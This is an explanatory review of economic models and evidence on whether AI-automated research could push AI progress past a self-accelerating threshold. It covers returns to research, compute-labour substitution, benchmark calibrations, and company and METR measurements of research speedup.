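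These factors need not stay constant. AI might help a lot with one part of the work, such as making software run faster on existing chips, and hardly at all with another, such as choosing what to train on. If training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the part AI cannot improve dominates the cost. Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

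Another problem is that Jones's model counts researchers in a single total, so enough copies of a weak researcher equal one strong researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that on that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead splits research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains increase the amount of work a computer does on tasks AI can already perform, and capability gains increase the share of tasks AI can perform.

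Greater efficiency is not enough if people must still do some of the tasks. Suppose they must do 10 percent, and no amount of other work can substitute for it. Even if the remaining 90 percent took no time or resources, and everyone moved to the tasks that need a person, research would run at most ten times as fast. Cutting the human share to 1 percent raises this limit to 100 times. But automating more tasks without making the software more efficient only divides the same computers among more tasks.

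Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, defined much like r, and shows that both must exceed one for progress to keep accelerating by itself. The smaller return determines the long-run outcome, so a return of 1.2 on efficiency cannot make up for a return of 0.8 on capability. In this model AI never quite automates every task, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if the human share shrinks fast enough. Full automation could therefore be too late a warning sign.

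### A reproduction number for improvements

The recursive reproduction number of Burtsev, here written R, shows whether one small extra improvement at a laboratory today will grow into a larger lead or fade. It is unrelated to the R of an epidemic except in its arithmetic, and combines the potential feedback, the share that survives testing, review and training, and the rate at which research gets harder:

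R = (strength of feedback × share of gains that gets through) / growing difficulty.

Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, as the fall in the cost of a fixed set of research tasks. On that scale, the model of fully automated research has a feedback strength of λ and a difficulty of β. If every gain gets through, R is λ/β, or 1.2 in the example. If only 80 percent gets through, R falls to 0.96, even though the loop formally meets Eth and Davidson's condition.

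Burtsev also calculates how fast a small lead grows near the threshold. If v is the current speed of progress, σ the difficulty and τ the delay before an improvement feeds back into research,

growth rate of the lead ≈ vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ).

If vσ = 1 per year (for example, because costs fall about sevenfold a year and β is 0.5), then with a half-year delay and R = 1.1, the lead grows at a rate of 0.1/1.55, or about 6.5 percent a year, and takes about 11 years to double. With R = 0.9, it shrinks by about 7 percent a year. After two years, a lead that started at 10 percent would be a little over 11 percent in the first case and a little under 9 percent in the second. That difference would be too small to notice while costs are falling sevenfold a year, so the point where R crosses one would not be visible on a chart of AI progress.

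At R = 2 the lead doubles in about 1.3 years. Adding researchers or computers raises v, which makes the lead grow faster, but the delay limits the speedup. At R = 1.1 and a delay of half a year, the lead would take at least about 3.6 years to double even with unlimited effort, because it would multiply by only 1.1 on each half-year trip around the loop, as in the basic model of a feedback loop.

#### Crossing the threshold and falling back

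Burtsev simulates five futures that differ only in the strength of feedback. Capability runs from 0 for today's AI to 1 for the best the current approach can achieve, with human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, at 0.8. To fit surveys of experts, Burtsev set human-level AI to arrive after 24 years without feedback. As in the earlier example, the difficulty rises without limit near 1, but the share of gains that gets through also rises, starting from a half. R therefore climbs at first and later falls. The columns for R come from Burtsev's formula, and the dates from the simulations.

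| Strength of feedback | R at the start | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a feedback strength of 0.5, R stays well below one, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. With a strength of 3, R rises above one when capability is about a ninth of the way to its limit, peaks at 1.06, and falls back below one when capability reaches about 0.3, well before human-level AI. Human-level AI arrives 11 years earlier.

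Those years depend on the strength of feedback over the whole path, including the stretches where R is below one, and not just on the crossing. With a strength of 2.8, R would peak at 0.99, and the dates would be only slightly later. The threshold matters more in the last row, where R stays above one until after superintelligence and the gap between the two milestones shrinks from 72 years to about half a year.

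Burtsev picked these values to show different patterns and says that no direct measurements constrain how strong the feedback is or how fast research gets harder. The table shows how such a loop could behave but is not evidence about timing.

### Several laboratories in one loop

Two laboratories can be supercritical together even if neither is alone, as in the earlier example of two equal laboratories. Real laboratories are unequal and share unequally. Suppose Laboratory A has a gain of 0.8 and Laboratory B has a gain of 0.5. Each improvement at A also leads to 0.6 improvements at B, which reads A's papers and uses its tools, and each improvement at B leads to 0.2 improvements at A.

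A starts with 100 units of improvement and B with none. After one trip around the loop, A has 80 and B has 60. After the second, A has 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76 units and B has 78. A's total then rises to 78 after four trips, 92 after ten and 120 after twenty. Without B, A would have only about 1 unit left after twenty trips. An inspector who watched only A for the first two trips would have seen its total fall and might have concluded that the loop's gain was safely below one.

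The combined gain here is about 1.03, and both totals end up growing at that rate. Two laboratories that are each subcritical are supercritical as a pair if the product of the two flows between them exceeds the product of the amounts by which their own gains fall short of one. Here the product of the flows is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the product of the shortfalls is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the flow from B to A fell from 0.2 to 0.15, the first product would be 0.09 and every improvement would eventually fade. If B returned nothing, the loop would not close, and the combined gain would be 0.8 however much B learned from A.

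Burtsev simulates three worlds. In the first, secretive laboratories share little, and the leader starts with a gain of one. In the second, three laboratories, each with a gain below one, share a great deal but put in 20 percent less effort than the reference case. In the third, rival blocs put in 20 percent more effort but take a year to benefit from one another's advances, and their combined gain is about 1.15. The rival blocs reach human-level AI first, after about 9 years. But the open laboratories go from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 4.5 for the blocs and 6.1 for the secretive laboratories. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of openness because several settings differ between the worlds. It does illustrate that total effort is a poor guide to how strongly a group of laboratories amplifies its own progress.

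The same arithmetic applies to different fields of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both feedback across research sectors and feedback through the wider economy, which can pay for more research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

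### Growth towards infinity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite AI. Some models predict it by a particular date, as Jones's does when r is above one, but this only shows that some factor they leave out must become dominant before then. Ord also attributes much of the prediction to a simplification in the equations, which assume that every improvement feeds back into research instantly.

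AI developers must design, train and test each new system, so each trip around the loop takes some minimum time. Only a finite number of trips then fit into any period, and each trip adds a finite amount. Ord considers a loop that adds A² to A on every trip. Starting from 2, A goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after every trip.

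To reach infinity by a definite date, the loop must go round infinitely many times before then, so the generation time must shrink towards zero. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how this might happen. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI running on them does the work behind each doubling. After the first doubling the AI works twice as fast and needs one year for the next, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

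For growth to become infinite by a definite date, the generation time must shrink towards zero, and it must do so fast enough. If the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a million trips take about 14 years, but the total keeps growing without limit as trips continue. Ord proves that infinite growth by a definite date requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and A to be able to grow without limit. The gains can be almost any size. A loop that adds less and less each time can reach infinity if its trips shorten slightly faster than in the example, but even a loop with gigantic gains cannot if its trips shorten only as fast as in the example.

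Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall indefinitely. AI can rewrite its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, in seconds, but improvements to the scaffolding probably run out quickly if the model stays the same. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades. If the generation time falls to some minimum and each trip around the loop then improves A by a constant percentage, growth first accelerates, then settles into a faster exponential, and finally levels off at whatever limit applies. There would still be an acceleration threshold, but acceleration would last only as long as the trips kept getting shorter.

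Measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth will become infinite. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would speed up forever without ever becoming infinite, yet many models fitted to those three rates would predict infinite growth by a definite date. Measuring r above one over some range is only limited evidence of an explosion, since r can change outside that range. Ruling out infinite growth would not make the loop safe. If automation made research ten times as fast, with no acceleration afterwards, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

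Ord also points out that whether growth accelerates can depend on the scale used to measure it, which bears on whether the acceleration threshold is a natural one. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, but Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so their odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. By contrast, taking logarithms does not change whether growth reaches infinity by a definite date. The choice of scale is less of a problem for software efficiency, which has a meaningful unit in the computing needed for a given job. It is a serious problem for general scores of AI capability, because a change of scale could move the point at which they seem to accelerate.

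### Computing power that research labour cannot replace

The most common objection to self-accelerating AI research is that researchers need computers to test ideas such as new training methods. If the stock of computers is fixed, automation adds researchers but no computing power for their experiments.

In a mild version of the objection, the two inputs can partly replace each other. If labour accounts for half of research effort, doubling labour alone raises effort by about 41 percent. Progress then accelerates only if λ × 0.5 > β. In the earlier example, where λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and progress slows.

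A stronger version is that labour and computing are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and six months of waiting for experiments. A thousand times as many researchers might reduce the thinking to almost nothing, but the project would still take at least six months. Adding researchers could therefore at most double the speed of progress.

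Eth and Davidson offer several replies. More efficient software lets the same computers run more experiments. In the project above, doubling the efficiency of training would cut the wait from six months to three. AI researchers could also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from earlier models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. With abundant labour, a lab could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. Some kinds of progress, such as better prompts and scaffolding, need little computing.

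The reply that experiments will need less compute is strongest for experiments of a fixed size. If the experiments that matter most are about as large as the training runs of the leading models, better software may lead to larger runs instead of more of them. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden argue that the largest training runs have grown along with the supply of computers, so researchers have not been able to run more experiments of that size in recent years either, and software has improved anyway.

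That is a good answer to the claim that more experiments drove past progress, but larger computers may also have helped by giving researchers new easy improvements to find at each increase in scale. A fixed stock of computers would end this. Eth and Davidson accept that both effects could matter and lower their best guess for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2, a range that still includes the threshold.

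Evidence on whether labour can replace computing power is limited. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) found that the two were substitutes in one version of its analysis and complements in another. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs two of Cunningham's team, considered shortages of data and of computing power for training, experiments and running AI researchers. It did not find the evidence for any of these shortages overwhelming, and could not rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

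#### How much acceleration would matter

Davidson and Houlden assume the mild version of the objection and simulate what happens after an AI company replaces every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their median case, λ is 0.6, labour accounts for half of research effort and β is 0.25, so r starts at 1.2. r then falls by the same amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at a ceiling, which they estimate is 6 to 16 years away at the recent pace of AI progress. Automation also immediately speeds up software progress by a factor between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.

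They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and their estimate of the distance to the ceiling is largely guesswork.

In the median case, r falls steadily from 1.2 to zero, so it drops below one after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. The acceleration before then is slight. Even if r stayed at 1.2, software would have to double 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before the pace of progress doubled. Most of the speed in this case comes from the initial eightfold jump, which would also happen if r were a little below one. Acceleration matters more than this jump only if r starts much higher or the ceiling is far away.

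Training time is a second possible obstacle. If every generation needs months of training, faster research cannot shorten the total time by much. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each gain to train faster. If efficiency improved thirtyfold, they could train in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing. Davidson and Houlden model this by assuming that progress needs one extra doubling of software each time its pace doubles, and their probabilities change by no more than about two percentage points. Ord's minimum generation time would eventually stop training from getting shorter, though perhaps only after very large gains.

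Another objection applies even if computing is plentiful. In Jones's model, λ stays the same however many researchers there are, so a developer can progress as fast as it likes by adding enough of them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try one change before they can plan the next. Training runs also have steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million automated researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work.

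Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much effort research can use at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work can raise this ceiling. If it rises as fast as the supply of automated researchers, the usual condition on r still applies. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than the software improves, an explosion comes later. If it rises only enough to support exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

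Past growth rates cannot distinguish these cases, because human researchers were probably too few to reach the ceiling. In this model, an r above one would no longer guarantee an explosion, though an r below one would still rule it out. AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies start with the same knowledge and can share their code and records directly. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but perhaps only once. To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, with a fixed period to do it. This would show the group size at which extra agents begin to repeat one another's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

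## Estimates of how close AI research is to that threshold

The cleanest test would be to hold the number of researchers and computers fixed and see whether AI progress speeds up anyway, but no AI company has published such a test. Economists have instead estimated the strength of the loop from past growth rates, how AI companies divide their budgets, and benchmark scores. Most central estimates are close to the acceleration threshold, and most of their ranges include it.

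### Returns to research in the past

Researchers usually estimate the returns to research, r. In Jones's model, if research effort and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates for some time, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every nine months while effort doubles every twelve, r is 12/9, or about 1.3.

Tadepalli lists published estimates of r. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it for chess. Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for computer vision and language models, measuring effort by the number of papers published in each field.

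| Field | Best estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill's best estimate for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, is also above one, but its range is wide. Only the range for language models lies entirely above one. Language models matter most here, but Ho and Whitfill put little trust in their estimate for that field.

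Counting only papers about language leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, most language models use residual connections, which let a signal skip layers of the network and were inspired by work in computer vision. Counting a single company's staff and computers also leaves out academic research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at the companies, so including it would raise r. If efficiency and a company's own effort each doubled three times, r would be 1, but if the total effort behind those gains doubled only twice, r would be 1.5.

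The measure of software progress is also weak. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume steady progress, although models that reason through a problem step by step may have sped it up. They also doubt that Jones's model holds for much faster growth. Jones wrote it for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas automated research might multiply the workforce by a large factor in a few years.

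Computing power affects the estimate more than any of the factors above. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025, when spending on computing rose about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. If computing accounts for two thirds of research effort, total effort rose about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency rose about threefold a year, so r is roughly 0.95.

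If labour accounts for the other third, automating research on a fixed stock of computers means dividing every estimate of r by three, because only labour grows. The estimate for computer vision falls from 1.26 to 0.42, and the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. Even the top of the range for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07. Whether r exceeds one therefore depends almost entirely on whether more labour can make up for a fixed supply of computing.

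### Whether labour can replace computing

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily companies replace employees with computing. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its computing per employee when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. If each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing, the elasticity is zero.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that, when computing is fixed, the condition for accelerating progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour. If the elasticity is above one, progress accelerates when r is above one. If it is exactly one, r times labour's share of research effort must be above one, as in the division by three. If it is below one, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software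 improves. A fixed team of people could then set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Treating that increase as a response to prices gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means a company would use about six times as much computing per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of computing.

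But the companies were also training ever larger models, and a larger model may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the research input is the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

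The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing each company spent on research, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on research as on training, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. This fixes the number of full-size experiments at a third of a training run, whatever happened to wages and prices, which makes experiments look like an input that nothing can replace. They acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The fraction is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent.

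An elasticity a little below one would also have very different consequences from an elasticity near zero. If labour and computing each account for half of research effort, and the elasticity is σ, unlimited labour can raise effort by at most a factor of

2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

If compute is fixed and cognitive labor grows without limit, the maximum speedup of AI research depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. With equal weight on both inputs, the maximum is 2× at σ = 0.5, about 30× at σ = 0.83 (the figure in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*), and 512× at σ = 0.9. Acceleration would eventually stop in all three cases, but in the last two AI could improve a great deal first.

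### A calibration with benchmark scores

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback from better AI to research has to be to cross the threshold, and compare that with what AI companies report, instead of choosing an elasticity. As before, r multiplied by the effect of capability on research effort and by the effect of software efficiency on capability must exceed one.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Across past models, each doubling of training computation has added about 4.5 points to the score, so the last factor is 6.5 when the calculation uses natural logarithms. They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling computation.

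They set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency, the number of researchers and the computing available for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. The condition becomes

1 × 6.5 × x > 1,

where x is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the index. The threshold is x = 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

One extra point corresponds to software that is about 15 percent more efficient. Since r is 1, research then needs about 15 percent more effort to keep up its pace. If the better AI system provides at least that much, progress no longer depends on adding people or computers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so on these assumptions Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15 percent.

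Claude Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies gave conflicting results on whether AI helped programmers at all, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its technical staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, which would make the true figure even lower.

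#### What the average can hide

The 9 percent figure is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, so the effect at the latest point may be higher. If the effect rose evenly from zero, its latest value would be about 17 percent, nearly twice the average, and it would have passed 15 percent about two points before the end. The average therefore does not rule out that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

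The latest effect depends heavily on the size of the total gain. Assuming the effect rose evenly, it would now exceed 15 percent only if the total gain were more than about 3.4-fold. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which imply a latest effect of about 4 to 9 percent. Staff productivity also overstates the effect on research as a whole, which needs computing as well as labour. If labour accounts for half of research effort, even the fourfold gain gives a latest effect of only about 9 percent.

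Surveys are a weak basis for any of these figures. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticised its use of a staff survey, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing could affect the answers. METR's research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

#### What the returns to research can change

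The estimate of 1 for r is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast software efficiency improves, and use the estimate for training language models up to 2023. The table shows what each rate would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | r | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
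| First stage of training, small models | 1.5× | 0.37 | 42% |
| First stage of training, largest models | 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| First stage of training, the estimate they use | 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| All software | 3.5× | 1.1 | 13% |
| All software, a 2026 estimate | 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

At the fastest rate, the average effect of 9 percent would already be above the threshold, while at the slowest, even 17 percent would be less than half of what is needed. The difference between small and large models also suggests that some improvements work only when training runs keep growing, so r may be lower on a fixed stock of computers than the historical figures imply.

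Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that computing now accounts for 5 percent of research spending and keeps growing at that rate while everything else triples every year, effort would be growing about 4.5-fold a year. That would lower r to about 0.7 and raise the threshold to about 21 percent per point. No company publishes the share itself, so outsiders can't do this calculation properly.

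Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate x that needs no survey. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by a measure of how well a more capable system substitutes for more copies of a weaker one. They take that measure from a 2023 study, which implies a value between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, x reaches 15 percent only if at least half of all research spending goes to running AI systems, and at 0.15 only if all of it does. If the share is a tenth, x is at most 3 percent. This estimate is the strongest reason in their data to think the threshold is still far away. But the 2023 study looked at much weaker models, and the method assumes that enough copies of a weak system can match a strong one, which is doubtful for research.

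### Separate estimates for efficiency and capability

Tadepalli set out to remove that assumption with a model that requires separate returns above one for the efficiency of AI and for the share of research tasks it can do. Both returns can be estimated from public data, and the estimates are very different.

Tadepalli's main evidence on efficiency is the price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for better hardware, this price fell about 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates from training and arrives at an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold, so the return on efficiency is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

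The combined estimate is about 6 percent above the level at which the return would be exactly one. The four estimates behind it vary widely. The fall in running costs alone would give a return of 1.36, and the older figures for training language models and for computer vision give 1.15 and 1.07. The fourth counts only the improvements that help equally at every scale, and gives about 0.1.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks and which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 percent success rate. If AI can do every task up to its horizon, the question is how much research work consists of longer tasks. From the 96 tasks in METR's test, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs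 a person.

The time horizon of AI models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing. If computing were fixed, only the software progress would continue, and it would cut the share of work that needs people by about two thirds each year. The resulting estimate of the return on capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

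Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the uncertain inputs. The returns on capability and efficiency were both above one in 49 percent of the draws. Only the return on capability was above one in 37 percent, and only the return on efficiency in 7 percent. The 49 percent figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, much of it from before AI did a large part of the research, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws.

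Two choices in the model raise its estimates. First, it measures research effort by staff numbers and leaves out the computing used in experiments. If effort had grown as fast as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, which includes that computing, the return on efficiency would be about 0.8. Second, the model measures a task's difficulty only by its length. METR's tasks are largely software tasks with checkable answers, and some short tasks that need good judgement may resist automation longer than long tasks that don't. The second choice mostly affects the return on capability, which has more room to fall before it drops below one.

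### What companies see from the inside

AI companies can observe their own researchers, which gives more recent evidence than any of these calculations. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of its staff. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000.

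OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March.

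OpenAI does not expect the overall pace of research to keep up with these figures. Agents take over the easiest work first, so the work left to people becomes the bottleneck. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown, and the company cannot say how much of the rise came from the agents.

Growth in code output may overstate growth in research progress. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, reasons that if coding once took half of an engineer's time and the rest of the job could not speed up or shrink, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now write a lot of code that would not have been worth the trouble before. They may test many more ideas without finding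 good ones any more often.

In a METR experiment, agents looked for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. METR compared their cost with that of human contributors, whose labour costs roughly $2,500 per 1 percent of speedup. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that buying more AI labour does little for research at present, although the agents' progress curve comes from a single run.

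#### METR's study of Anthropic

METR has also measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving overall. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

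The estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is nevertheless confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change.

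Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, to avoid helping other developers, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic was also more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the company told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it called an overall figure above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator.

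If the overall pace of progress doubles while computation keeps growing at the same rate, the pace of research must have more than doubled. In the industry-wide figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect, training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, so computation provided a little over half of the growth in capability. If the growth of computation has not sped up and the overall pace is now 1.9 times what it was, software must be improving about three times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. At the lower estimate of 1.4 times, software would be improving about twice as fast.

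### Why a faster pace does not reveal the gain

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that naively extrapolating METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, which gives this estimate some support. But the extrapolation assumes that AI's contribution will keep growing, and the current speed of research does not show that it will.

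Suppose a company introduces a coding agent that gives its research productivity a one-time doubling. If r = 1 and the extra effort is not wasted, its software at first improves twice as fast. The research then runs through the easier ideas sooner, and progress slows to its old rate. The company ends up with one extra doubling of efficiency, worth seven or eight months of progress at that rate. Now suppose another company's agent also doubles productivity today, but each new version adds more than the last, by enough to put the gain above one. The two companies look the same today, and telling them apart requires knowing how much a further improvement in AI adds to research, rather than how much AI adds in total.

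METR's data are somewhat more informative than this because they cover a year. A one-off doubling of productivity would give at most seven or eight months of extra progress at r = 1, but METR's main estimate implies a full extra year. Either productivity rose much more than twofold, or it kept rising, or r is well above one, or some of the progress had other causes. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. A growing contribution from AI seems the most natural explanation for much of the rest, but that contribution could grow even if the feedback loop's gain were below one, for example 0.7.

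The length of tasks that AI can complete, or its time horizon, has the same limitation. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In Tadepalli's model, this faster rate would raise the return on capability from 3.45 to about 4.1 but leave the return on efficiency, which is closer to the threshold, at 1.07. Uncertainty about horizon growth accounts for almost none of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result, while uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45 percent.

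The harder tasks in the November tests also give some evidence about which parts of AI research would accelerate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction needs similar judgement, which is hard to train because it can take months to find out whether a choice was good.

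Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Their condition for acceleration involves only the narrow kind. AI might therefore quickly become very good at making training cheaper and solving mathematical problems, while improving much more slowly at work with no clear measure of success. The Epoch index combines scores from many tests with definite answers, so it could register such an acceleration without showing how far it extends to other kinds of work.

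### Measurements that would narrow the range

Several of the missing numbers already exist inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the training computation of their recent models, which would show how fast software efficiency has improved since 2024. They also ask how companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems. With those shares, researchers could estimate r without guessing how much weight each input deserves, and could calculate x from the share spent on AI systems. Efficiency growth appears to be the most valuable number a company could release, since Tadepalli finds that knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about acceleration, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent.

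A company could test whether labour can replace computing by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their results. This would be expensive, but varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice both, although their answers would have the usual weaknesses of a survey.

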